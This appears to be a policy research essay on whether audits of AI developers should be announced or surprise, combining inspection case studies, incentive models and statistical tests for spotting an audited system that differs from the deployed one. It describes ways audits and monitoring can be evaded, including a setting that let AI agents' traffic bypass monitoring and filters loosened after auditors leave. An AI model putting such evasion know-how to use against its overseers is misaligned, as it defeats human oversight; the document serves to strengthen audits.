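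Nobody knows how the hospitals did it. Admissions and lengths of stay hardly changed, and neither did infections or the other safety measures the researchers looked at. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports the researchers' view that the effect does not seem to come from any of the things inspectors concentrate on, and that doctors and nurses may just pay more attention when someone is watching. Arora, quoted in The Rheumatologist, wondered whether hospitals were making a concerted effort to follow safe practices or something else was going on. The finding needs some caution because the mechanism is unknown and the confidence interval almost touches zero.

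The study included no announced visits, so it cannot show whether unannounced inspections work better than announced ones. If its finding is right, though, it suggests that even surprise inspections have a limited effect, with people changing what they do within a week of an inspector's arrival and changing back when the inspector leaves. The Joint Commission's response is consistent with this. *Patient mortality drops during inspections, Joint Commission responds to study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the commission urged hospitals to treat every week as if it were inspection week, which the commission's unannounced visits were already meant to achieve.

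AI developers would be subject to the same effect. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. An auditor who arrives unannounced should therefore trust records of the weeks before the visit more than how staff behave during it. It is unknown whether the effect wears off when an evaluator works in the office for six months, since the hospital visits lasted only a week.

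### When the warning leaks

Staff can also undo the surprise of an unannounced inspection by warning their colleagues. American law forbids anyone to warn a coal mine that federal inspectors are coming. At Upper Big Branch, a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia where an explosion killed 29 men in April 2010, staff routinely warned the miners underground when inspectors arrived on the site. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration found in a review of its own conduct that these warnings let foremen correct violations before the inspectors could see them (MSHA, 2012).

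The notice can't have been much longer than the inspectors' journey from the gate, but it was still useful. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, admitted conspiring to give the warnings, falsify the books that recorded safety examinations and alter the ventilation before inspectors could get underground. According to the US Department of Labor, he testified that these practices helped the company avoid detection. A federal court convicted the mine's chief of security of lying to MSHA about the warnings. At a US Senate hearing, a senator recalled that a miner, Jeffrey Harris, had testified that Massey's mines followed safety laws only when inspectors were present.

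Other mine operators also received or passed on warnings of inspections. Two weeks after the explosion, MSHA began a blitz of inspections at 57 mines. Separately, International Coal News reports, it took over the phone lines at four underground mines before anyone could announce that inspectors had arrived. At a mine in Bell County, Kentucky, inspectors still overheard an employee on another phone telling workers to shut off the conveyor belts because inspectors were outside, according to the Portland Press Herald. In 2012 a truck driver reportedly used his radio to warn another West Virginia mine (ISHN, *Illegal advance notice of mine inspections still going on*). Later that year, prosecutors charged a former president of a Massey subsidiary who, according to ISHN's *Mining exec charged for giving "heads up" on MSHA inspections* (2012), had helped other Massey mines get warnings.

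These are criminal cases and testimony, with no comparison group, so they can't show how much cleaner a mine looks when it has been warned. MSHA caught at least two mines giving warnings during the blitz, but the true number may be higher because a discreet call is hard to detect. The warnings also didn't hide every violation. After the truck driver's tip-off, inspectors still wrote up 14 violations, including accumulations of combustible material, and Upper Big Branch had an extensive record of violations despite its lookouts. A mine can stop a conveyor belt as soon as a warning comes, but it needs more time to remove the coal dust that has built up around the belt.

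The accounting firm KPMG exploited a different kind of leak. Its American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects a confidential selection of the firm's audits, so KPMG always knew that inspectors would come but not which audits they would examine. According to a 2019 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, former employees of the regulator who had joined KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits and altered the files. The firm admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million to settle these and other charges.

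KPMG had already finished the audits, so it could improve only the paperwork. It could do that only because it knew which files to work on, since reworking the files of every audit it had done would have been a vast job. Knowing in advance what an auditor will examine can therefore be as useful as knowing the date. We don't know from this case how much it improved KPMG's inspection results.

Some of an AI developer's staff would know that an audit was coming because they would have to prepare for it. Before evaluators can examine the developer's systems, somebody has to vet the evaluators, issue them with laptops, open accounts for them and arrange for staff to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues list this sort of work as a reason why truly unannounced reviews would be difficult and costly.

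### Why the results differ

The Danish trial looks like an exception, because hospitals that knew the inspection date did about as well as those that didn't. In the other cases, counties with a published calendar cleaned up for the day, miners with a few minutes' warning shut off belts and altered the ventilation, and accountants with an inspection list rewrote files.

One explanation is that many of the things the Danish inspectors rated take months to build, so that a date in the diary is of little use. The best evidence that speed matters comes from within Zou's study, where the calendar was the same for everybody but some industries could respond to it more easily than others. Large gaps were more common in counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing. Those plants run at roughly 60% of capacity on average, so they can shift production from one day to the next at little cost. Power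 plants emit far more, but many run around the clock and would find it very expensive to slow down for a day, and counties with a lot of them showed no such tendency. (This is a correlation across counties, and there may be other differences between places with sawmills and places with power stations.)

The time needed to make changes probably doesn't fully explain the Danish result. Staff could surely have followed several of the 113 indicators more carefully for two days, such as those for checking a patient's identity or the safety steps around surgery. Ehlers and colleagues analysed six critical safety standards of this kind together and again found no significant difference, although the estimate was imprecise. If quick changes didn't happen either, the likelier reason is that nobody had much to gain from them. The Danish hospitals' results would have no consequences, and Zou's counties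 similarly made no visible effort when they were comfortably below the limit.

Preparation therefore seems to matter most when the organisation has a strong reason to care about the result and can change what is being inspected quickly and easily, rather than needing months to build it. Paying closer attention for a week is one of the quickest and easiest changes to make, which would explain why American hospitals could do it with no warning and why it didn't last.

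### What an AI developer could change in time

The table below applies this reasoning to five things that an AI audit might examine. It is an inference from studies of hospitals, air pollution, mines and accountants. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has measured them at an AI developer.

| What the auditor examines | How fast the developer could change it | How much notice is likely to distort the finding |
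|---|---|---|
| Filter settings | Minutes to hours | A great deal, if the auditor tests only the current settings |
| Sign-offs | Days for new ones; days or weeks to fill in missing old ones | A great deal for the period after the notice, and less for earlier periods unless someone alters the files |
| Staffing | Days to lend people to a team; months to hire and train them | A fair amount for a headcount on the day, and little for an average over the year |
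| Records of how a model was trained | The training itself is over; someone could edit or remove files in days | Little for what happened, more for what the files show |
| Safety culture | Months or years | Little for the culture itself, a good deal for what staff say about it |

An AI developer could tighten its filters before an audit and loosen them afterwards. These filters block or flag dangerous requests and answers, and their strictness is often a number in a configuration file. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, where changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. A fix can be just as small a change, and so can undoing it after the auditors have left. The developer also has a reason to loosen its filters again, since strict ones annoy customers by blocking harmless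 requests.

Sign-offs and training records are closer to the KPMG case. The work is in the past, and what remains is the paper. Most developers would presumably stop short of altering it, but a manager who learns that the auditor wants the files for a particular model can at least have them tidied, and may call that good housekeeping. (Certificates showing that staff have attended a safety course are easier still. A week of compulsory sessions will produce them.)

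Developers also differ in how much they have at stake. By analogy with Zou's counties, those with the most reason to prepare are close to a threshold that matters to them, such as the level in their own safety policy above which they have promised stricter safeguards. A developer far from any threshold may not prepare, and an auditor could give it a month's warning without losing much.

Safety culture is the hardest row to place. Nobody can make engineers comfortable about reporting problems in a fortnight, so advance notice should not change the culture itself. It can change the evidence, though, because auditors rely on interviews, questionnaires and counts of the concerns that staff have raised, and a manager can influence all of these with one e-mail about how to speak to visitors. A low count may also mean that staff are afraid to raise concerns. At Upper Big Branch, where witnesses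 said that managers had told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk, MSHA received no safety complaints from the miners in the roughly four years before the explosion.

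## When should an audit be announced, and when should it be a surprise?

Announcing an audit usually makes its results less accurate, but it can also get the developer to do more safety work than a surprise audit would. Which effect matters more depends largely on how much the developer stands to lose, as a small model shows.

### One audit in twelve months

A developer is supposed to follow a safety procedure every month, such as having a reviewer sign off on its releases. Following it costs c a month. An auditor checks one month of the year, and the developer pays a penalty F if it skipped the procedure that month. The developer cares only about c and F.

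Suppose the auditor names the month in advance. The developer then follows the procedure only in that month, and only if F is at least c. If the auditor instead picks the month at random and keeps it secret, each month has a 1 in 12 chance of being audited, so skipping the procedure in any month saves c and costs F/12 on average. The developer therefore follows the procedure all year if F/12 is at least c, and otherwise never.

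| Penalty | Surprise audit | Announced audit |
|---|---|---|
| F = c/2 | 0 compliant months; auditor finds a failure | 0 compliant months; auditor finds a failure |
| F = 6c | 0 compliant months; auditor finds a failure | 1 compliant month; auditor finds full compliance |
| F = 24c | 12 compliant months; auditor finds full compliance | 1 compliant month; auditor finds full compliance |

With a penalty of 24c, a surprise audit is clearly better. Skipping a month of safety work costs the developer 2c on average, twice what it saves, so the developer complies all year. With a penalty of 6c, skipping a month costs only c/2 on average, so the developer skips the work. A surprise audit then produces no safety work, while an announced one produces a month of it. A regulator who cared only about conduct would announce the audit whenever the penalty F was at least c but less than 12c.

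The announced audit reports full compliance at both of the higher penalties, when the true rate is 1 month in 12. The surprise audit's finding is right in every row, even where the threat of it did nothing to improve the developer's behaviour. (A single month can stand for the whole year here only because the developer does the same thing in all of them. If it complied in half the months, a surprise audit would pass it half the time.)

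Advance notice does no harm in the top row, because a penalty of c/2 is too small to be worth preparing for. The Danish hospital trial may be an example.

### Concentrating a weak threat

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies the same choice in policing and school testing. If the police have too few cars to cover a road and announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed up afterwards. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers may slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on the fine and the chance of getting caught. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated on a few things when people find it hard to comply. For pupils who find learning hard, this means telling them exactly what the test will cover.

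The months in the model correspond to stretches of road, and a developer facing a penalty of 6c corresponds to the pupil who finds learning hard. Naming one month concentrates the whole penalty on it. But a teacher who gives out the questions knows that the marks are weak evidence of how well pupils know the rest of the syllabus, whereas a reader of an audit summary may not know that the developer was told which month would be audited.

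A regulator can also concentrate a weak threat on some developers without telling them which months it will check. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance. Suppose a regulator oversees 12 developers and can check a total of 12 months' work a year, and the penalty for skipping a month is 6c, where c is the cost of a month's compliance. One surprise check at each developer produces no compliance, and one announced check at each produces 12 compliant months out of a possible 144. The regulator could instead pick six developers at random, tell them they will be checked this year, and check two secret months at each. The expected penalty for skipping a month would then be c, which is just enough to make those six comply all year and gives 72 compliant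 months.

The drawback is that the other six developers do nothing, and one of them may have the most dangerous model. The findings about the six under scrutiny would be accurate, but nobody could extend them to the rest.

### After the auditor has left

The model assumes that the developer doesn't find out when the year's audit has taken place. In practice the developer would notice. With a penalty of 24c, it would comply until the auditor came and then stop. Since the auditor is equally likely to come in any month, the developer would comply for 6.5 months on average instead of 12.

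One remedy is to give every month the same 1 in 12 chance of a visit, whatever happened in earlier months. The auditor would still make one visit a year on average, but about 35% of years would have none and 26% would have two or more. An auditor might find that hard to budget for, but the developer could never rule out a visit in the coming month.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best schedule for a regulator who inspects a firm repeatedly. In the model, the firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see quality, so the firm's revenue depends on what they believe it to be. Each inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the current quality, which the regulator publishes. There are no fines, so the firm makes an effort only because a bad result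 would hurt its reputation.

If the regulator only wants the firm to make a full effort at all times, it needs the fewest inspections on average when the chance of one is the same at every moment. With fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection, because the next one is furthest away. The dates have to be close enough together to keep it working even then, so inspections are more frequent than the rest of the cycle requires.

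Random inspections can be much less frequent than fixed ones and still keep the firm making a full effort. The firm does so only if the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) is always at least k(r+λ)/λ, where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future money, λ is how fast quality changes and k is the cost of effort. (A distant inspection counts for less because the firm discounts future money and because the effects of today's effort may have worn off by then.) In an example from Varas and colleagues, r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.22. If the unit of time is a year, fixed inspections can be at most 1.4 years apart, but random ones can average 3.2 years apart.

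Random timing has a drawback if the regulator also wants the information for its own sake, for example to help parents choose a school. Some visits will come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. The best schedule then combines fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a set period. When that period ends, it inspects some firms at once and the rest at random, at a constant rate regardless of how long they have been waiting. Fixed dates are best when the firm has good reasons to make an effort anyway and the regulator mostly wants to learn.

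Varas and colleagues seem to contradict Lazear about cost because they are solving a different problem. He favours predictable monitoring when monitoring is very expensive, while they favour fixed dates when inspections are cheap and random dates when they are expensive. Lazear's police have a limited number of patrols and want as much obedience as they can get from them. The regulator in the later paper insists on full effort from the firm and pays for however many inspections that takes. When inspections are cheap, the regulator inspects so often to gather information that the firm has no chance to slack, so fixed dates are enough. When they are expensive, it needs random dates, which keep the firm working with the fewest inspections. Evaluators of AI developers in 2026 are closer to Lazear's police, since they have few staff and can't order more visits.

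### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The weakest assumption is the penalty, F. Most outside evaluations of AI developers are voluntary, so F has to come mainly from damage to the developer's reputation, which happens only if people hear about a bad finding. If a developer can keep a bad finding private, as the companies in METR's pilot could by dropping out, F may be close to zero, and neither an announced audit nor a surprise one would change its behaviour.

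Customers would also have to care about what an audit finds, because Varas and colleagues' model assumes that the firm's income rises and falls in proportion to what people believe about its quality. A company that buys a coding assistant may not pay less for it after reading that the developer's internal tools had no safety sign-off, because most of the danger falls on other people. Insurers, investors and the developer's own staff might react more strongly. Varas and colleagues note that with an unlimited fine, a very small chance of inspection would be enough. They expect limited fines to move the best schedule towards fixed dates, because the firm would then need less watching.

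Their inspections also reveal everything, which evaluators can't do in four days. If an auditor in the twelve-month model notices a skipped procedure only half the time, the penalty must be at least 24c, instead of 12c, for a surprise audit to deter the developer from skipping it. Short audits therefore weaken deterrence as well as measurement.

The choice also depends on how quickly the developer can change what is being audited. Varas and colleagues find that random inspection is best in the limit where quality changes very fast, because a firm that knows the date can prepare just before it. They compare this with teaching, where surprise quizzes suit material that pupils could cram the night before and scheduled exams suit material that takes sustained study. By this reasoning, an auditor should check filter settings and sign-offs without notice, but could announce a review of safety culture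 months ahead.

The twelve-month model probably understates the benefit of notice when most of the cost of an improvement comes at the start. Lending two reviewers to a team costs money every month, so the developer has a reason to take them back in December. A tool for monitoring AI agents costs a lot to build but perhaps little to run, so a developer that builds one for an announced audit may well leave it on afterward.

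Self-reporting is another reason to prefer fixed dates. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model a regulator that wants a firm both to comply and to report when it doesn't. They find that the regulator gets the most compliance from predictable, periodic inspections, which it suspends while the firm admits to a problem. But the firm in their model falls in and out of compliance at random times, and its effort changes only how often this happens, so it can't quickly fix a problem before an inspection it knows is coming. That assumption is reasonable for a stubborn flaw in a monitoring system, but not for missing paperwork, which a developer could supply just before an announced audit.

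Inspections don't burden the firm in Varas and colleagues' main model, but an audit takes up a developer's time. The auditor can therefore offer fewer visits as a small reward for good results. Varas and colleagues mention that British inspectors visited outstanding schools every five years and inadequate ones every two. One policy in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* goes further. Audits take place in only two of 12 rounds, but once the auditor sees a large enough discrepancy, they take place in every remaining round.

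### The case for notice

Some of the reasons for giving notice are practical. The engineer who understands a safeguard may be on holiday when a surprise team arrives. Auditors need enough computing power to run and repeat their tests, and Brundage and colleagues add that the developer's staff should be available to help with the auditing tools. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run to accommodate an unannounced review, which could be very expensive.

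Most of this preparation doesn't depend on the date. The developer can vet the auditors, issue their laptops and reserve the computing power once, long before anyone schedules an audit. METR's six researchers at Anthropic could in principle open a set of logs any morning without an appointment. If the right engineer is away, the auditor can copy the records that day and hold the interview the following week. Standing access doesn't help with the training run, but an auditor can read incident files without stopping it.

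A surprise audit is harder to carry out when records have to be assembled first. The auditor who ran out of time in the sign-off example would have done better to ask for the scattered files a month earlier. But that request would also have shown someone at the company which files were missing while there was still time to write them. An auditor can limit this risk by asking for many more records than the audit needs and waiting until they arrive to choose which ones to read.

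Advance notice can also lead a developer to fix problems sooner, and the case for it is strongest when the flaw is dangerous. If a developer's monitoring misses some of its AI agents, it is better for the company to fix this after receiving notice in September than for an auditor to discover it in November. The auditor can still learn something about the period before the notice by asking for a list of everything the developer changed after receiving it, but only if the developer answers honestly.

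Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept unannounced reviews voluntarily, and the twelve-month model shows why. At either of the higher penalties, an announced audit costs the developer c. A surprise audit costs it 12c in safety work when the penalty is 24c, and a fine of 6c when the penalty is 6c. A developer will therefore choose notice if it can, unless it already follows the procedure all year and so would incur no extra cost from a surprise audit. This makes agreeing to surprise audits some evidence of good conduct, but refusing is weaker evidence of bad conduct, since an honest company may not want the disruption.

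Charnock and colleagues suggest using unannounced reviews alongside planned ones to test whether earlier conclusions still hold. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, reserving short-notice and unannounced inspections for AAL-4, the highest assurance level in their scheme. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a rich and determined cheat, and they think it might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment starts soon. It makes sense to wait that long for tamper-proof hardware, but an auditor needs no new technology to pick 20 release files without warning.

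### Date, topic, systems and records

An auditor can decide separately whether to give the developer advance notice of the date of the visit, the topic, the systems to be examined and the records the auditor will read. Keeping some of these secret has far greater drawbacks than keeping others secret.

The date is usually the most burdensome detail to withhold, for the reasons developers give. It is also easy to reveal. In the main runs of the benchmark on audit gaming, a random draw picks four of 12 rounds for audit, but the simulated company knows the result. A random schedule doesn't make audits a surprise if the developer has seen it, and a request for visitor passes could reveal the date just as well.

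Withholding the topic has fewer drawbacks, although the auditor's choice of staff may reveal it. A team that includes two biologists, for example, is probably not there to review sign-off forms. The auditor could instead announce six possible topics and pick two on arrival. A developer that prepared properly for all six would have done much useful work. The auditor should also keep the test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the developer can neither watch the tests nor influence them, partly so that it can't train its systems to pass.

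New York City's law on AI hiring tools requires independent bias audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. It proposes that regulators examine a small percentage of the audited systems in depth, without telling companies in advance which ones, and run each system alongside its developers and auditors to check that the data were real. If the regulator checks one system in 20 and always catches false data, the penalty has to be at least 20 times what a company gains by supplying them to deter false data. The companies described in the paper were strongly committed to complying, so the proposal is meant to stop bad habits from starting.

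The choice of records is the easiest detail to withhold. An auditor could announce in January that it will visit on 10 January next year to check sign-offs for all products, then pick one of the past 12 months at random when it arrives. The developer has a year's notice of the visit, but at each release it doesn't know whether that month will be checked. Skipping a sign-off costs it F/12 on average, the same as with a surprise visit. It can't relax after the audit either, because the audit comes after the year it covers.

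This works only if the developer can't easily fill in the missing forms in the first week of January. Reworking every audit file was too big a job for KPMG, but a developer might be able to add 30 sign-offs to a database in an afternoon. The method also works only for conduct that leaves a record. If nobody logs changes to a filter's settings, the auditor can see only how strict the filter is today, and has to keep the audit date secret to learn anything about how the developer normally runs it.

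## What can change in an AI system between the notice and the test, and can auditors tell?

A filter's strictness is one of many settings that a developer can change in an afternoon. The deployed system, meaning what users or staff run, is a model plus everything around it. The system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each user's message) is just text that the developer can edit. Routing rules determine which of several models answers a request. Other settings control which tools the model can use, such as a web browser, and how suspicious an account has to look before a person reviews it. If another version of the model already exists, switching to it may take only a one-line change to a configuration file.

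Most changes between the notice and the test have nothing to do with the audit. Suppose an auditor tells a developer on 1 June that it will test the safeguards on its chatbot on 15 June. On 3 June the developer releases a new version of the model that it has been planning for months. On 6 June a journalist publishes a way round the filters, and engineers tighten them that evening. On 10 June demand jumps, so the routing software starts sending short questions to a smaller, cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions this last kind of change, which a provider may make without bad intentions and without telling its customers. The system the auditor tests on 15 June is therefore different from the one in use when the notice arrived, even though nobody changed it to prepare for the audit.

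If the finding is supposed to cover May, the new filters make it wrong regardless of why the engineers tightened them. The reason matters more to a reader who wants to know about July, because the engineers will probably keep the filters tight if they were responding to a journalist, but may loosen them if they tightened them for the auditor.

### Testing the wrong system

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing the wrong conclusion from a partial or simplified unit of analysis, such as one component tested on its own. An auditor can make this error by testing a configuration that differs from the deployed system. Such a test is sometimes justified. METR, for example, wanted a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails because guardrails can hide what a model is able to do. But a test of the guardrails themselves has to use the ones customers get. The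 risk of error is greatest when the auditor works through a special audit interface, which may lack the deployed system's routing rules or use a different system prompt without anyone having considered the difference.

An auditor may also test only the best-behaved of a developer's systems. Suppose a developer runs ten systems, and its main chatbot answers 2% of dangerous requests while each of the other nine answers 10%. An auditor who tests only the chatbot reports 2%, but the average across the ten systems is 9.2%. If the chatbot handles 80% of all requests, the average across requests is 3.6%. Neither average is very reassuring if the danger comes from people looking for help with a weapon, because they can try all ten systems and use whichever one answers.

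This can happen even if the developer doesn't deliberately choose the best system. One product name can cover several models, with different ones for free and paying users, different countries, or a small group of customers trying out a new version. The auditor may not know which of these groups the audit account is in.

### Recording the system on the day of the notice

The auditor can ask in the notice for a record of the system as it stands that day, covering the model version, system prompts, filter settings, routing rules, tools and monitoring thresholds. If the developer is reluctant to hand over the files so early, it can send a hash of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so when the auditor sees the files, it can recalculate the hashes to check whether the files have changed.

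Recording the system is more practical than freezing it. A developer that discovers a hole in its filters can't leave it open for two weeks while waiting for the test. With a record, the developer can fix the hole at once, and the auditor can still see that the fix came after the notice. The auditor can then test both versions if the developer can still run the old one.

A developer could still make changes in the hours between reading the notice and calculating the hashes. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking for the settings as they stood the previous midnight, which many companies can recover from their change-tracking software. A bigger weakness is that matching hashes show only that the files are the same, not that the company's servers are running them. Hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of the software it has loaded, might one day show that they are.

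The auditor can also compare the change log for the notice period with the log for an equally long period before it. If a developer changed its filters twice in the fortnight before the notice and eleven times in the fortnight after it, the developer should explain the increase. The explanation may be good, as it was with the journalist. The auditor can request the log again a month after the audit to see whether the developer undid any of those changes. Both checks assume that the log is complete, which the sign-off tool in the earlier example was not.

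### Comparing the audit interface with ordinary accounts

Auditors can gather evidence beyond the developer's files by sending the same requests through the audit interface and through ordinary customer accounts, then comparing the answers. The customer accounts should be impossible for the developer to link to the auditor and, ideally, opened before the notice.

The auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs, rather than the exact wording, because a language model's answers vary. Turning off the deliberate randomness doesn't solve this. When Cai and colleagues tried it with two small models and 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. The researchers put this down to small differences in hardware and software.

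Suppose an auditor writes 400 requests that are close to the limit of what the developer's policy allows. The auditor sends a random 200 through the audit interface and the other 200 from ordinary accounts, then sorts the answers into three categories.

| Route | Refused | Partly answered | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit interface | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Ordinary accounts | 90 | 60 | 50 |
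| Expected on each route if the systems are the same | 105 | 55 | 40 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows above them. For each of the six observed counts, the auditor squares its difference from the expected count and divides by the expected count. The sum of the results is the chi-squared statistic, 2 × (15²/105 + 5²/55 + 10²/40), or about 10.2. If both routes led to the same system, chance would produce a value at least this large only about 0.6% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that something differs between the routes. The audit interface refused 60% of requests and the ordinary accounts refused 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 25.

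The auditor's ability to detect a difference depends on sample size. With 50 requests on each route and the same percentages, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 28% of the time, so the auditor would learn very little. With 200 on each route, the auditor would still miss a real gap of 5 points (60% against 55%) more than 80% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require about 1,500 requests on each route.

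*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chi-squared test to check companies that resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. The researchers' questions are much simpler than the ones in the example. They repeatedly ask the model to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours, because models pick some options more often than others and the pattern differs from one model to the next.

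Miao and colleagues ask five such questions, so they need to combine five results. An auditor who runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. Miao and colleagues convert each test's p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the systems are the same) into tan[π(½ − p)], average the five numbers, and convert the average T back into a single p-value, ½ − arctan(T)/π. One clear difference can then produce a low combined p-value even if the other tests are uninformative. If one question gives the 0.6% from the example and the other four give 50% each, the combined p-value is about 3%.

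The method worked very well when a reseller had replaced the model completely. Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of advertised and substituted model. For the four advertised models they studied more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests to the reseller, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. Collecting the 5,000 reference answers for each model cost at most 96 cents, and the auditor can reuse them.

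They also tried 26 configuration changes in which the reseller still supplied the right model. Some minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, often triggered an alarm, though the results varied a lot by model. These are false alarms to a customer who only wants to know whether the model is the right one, but they are useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the tested system is the deployed one. The misses are more worrying for the auditor. Under some of the changes that the researchers classed as large, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed every time.

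Questions about colours would also be unlikely to reveal a change to a filter for dangerous biology, because nothing in them would trigger the filter. The auditor needs simple questions to check the model and borderline requests to check the safeguards.

### What a comparison can miss

An alarm shows that the systems behave differently, but not why. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from an added tool or some other software change. To find the cause, the auditor has to check the change log and ask the engineers. If the log records no change that could explain the difference, the auditor has a much stronger reason to doubt the log.

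*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, hosted by nine companies, with Meta's originals and found that 11 differed. The test compares pairs of answers position by position and checks whether answers from the same source match more closely than answers from different sources. Some versions differed from the originals more than an entirely different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. The study dates from the summer of 2024 and covers hosting companies rather than the model's developer, so the proportion may be quite different today. Still, it suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume two services are the same because they use the same model name.

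Gao and colleagues also measured how often the test detected changes they had made themselves. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model compressed to save money or altered to leave a hidden mark in its text. It also detected brief extra training of a small Llama model on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when that training used computer code and the test involved continuing passages from Wikipedia. A developer that hurriedly retrained its model before an audit might therefore leave traces in answers unrelated to safety.

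Detection gets much harder when only some requests go to a different system. If one ordinary request in five in the earlier example went to the looser version and the rest to the version on the audit interface, the gap in refusals would shrink from 15 points to 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 4,200 requests on each route instead of about 170. Cai and colleagues found the same problem with Gao and colleagues' test. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy of a large Llama model, the test detected a difference about 5% of the time, the same rate as when there is no difference to detect.

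Miao and colleagues got more encouraging results for mixtures. In simulations with half the requests going to a substitute, their estimate of the share was typically off by about 6 percentage points after 250 requests and 3 points after 1,000. The two results are compatible, because Miao and colleagues mixed in entirely different models, while Cai and colleagues mixed in a compressed copy of the same one. An auditor can therefore detect a crude substitution quite easily, but may miss a subtle one that affects a minority of users. (Miao and colleagues drew their simulated answers from stored ones and assumed that the share was the same for every question, which made the task easier.)

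A developer that recognises an auditor's requests could also treat them differently from other users'. Questions from well-known test sets are the easiest to recognise, so auditors should write new questions that resemble ordinary use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers, cautions that passing it doesn't certify that a company is supplying the right model. The result applies only to the questions the auditor asked.

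Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or maker, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. The probabilities that the model assigned to each word it wrote are a better clue, because they are very sensitive to changes in the model. However, they also vary a little with the hardware, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025 some companies, including Anthropic, did not offer these probabilities to customers, but an auditor with inside access could reasonably ask for them.

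### When the system changes after the audit

Even if the two routes match on the day of the test, the developer can still loosen the filters the following week. The simplest check is to repeat a sample of the tests from ordinary accounts a few weeks later. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier answers from the same service can act as the reference, so an auditor who keeps the original answers can run the same kind of comparison over time.

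Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring for configuration drift, when settings move away from the ones the auditor examined. They also want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them stops being true. The auditor would have to allow for false alarms, since a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three a year for a system that never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce them but make small changes harder to detect.

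Ideally, an auditor would ask questions whose answers remain informative after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) works out when this is possible. In its setting, an auditor wants to measure the gap in how a model treats two groups of people, such as the difference between their loan approval rates. After the audit, the company may replace the model with any other of the same general type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if no such replacement could move the true gap more than ε from the auditor's estimate.

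Whether an auditor can achieve this depends on how flexible the model is. If a lender approves everyone whose income is above a certain level, the auditor can line up 1,000 applicants by income and ask about the one in the middle, then about the one in the middle of the half that must contain the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. As long as the lender still uses an income cut-off, it can't later change its decision on any of the 1,000 applicants without contradicting one of those ten answers.

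Now suppose the lender's model can produce any pattern of decisions. The auditor asks about 100 of the 1,000 applicants, picked at random, and the model approves 50. It is reasonable to estimate that the model would approve 50% of all applicants at the time of the test. But those 100 answers don't limit the model's decisions on the other 900, so the lender could later approve as few as 5% or as many as 95% of all applicants without changing any answer the auditor has seen.

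Yan and Zhang found a method that needs the fewest questions in the worst case, among methods that don't pick questions at random. At each step, it asks the question that would leave the least to find out if it got the least helpful answer. Finding that question takes far too much computation for realistic models, so they also designed a faster approximation.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random. In experiments with common types of model, those with more capacity to fit data were harder to audit robustly. The paper concludes that regulators need more than the ability to ask a model questions.

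Godinot and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result about models that give yes-or-no answers. It describes what a company could do in principle, and real language models may be harder to adjust precisely. When Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on code, its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed, which suggests that it can be difficult to change one behaviour without affecting others. But a developer can put a filter in front of a model to change its response to one topic and leave the rest alone. The theorem is probably too pessimistic about retraining and about right for filters.

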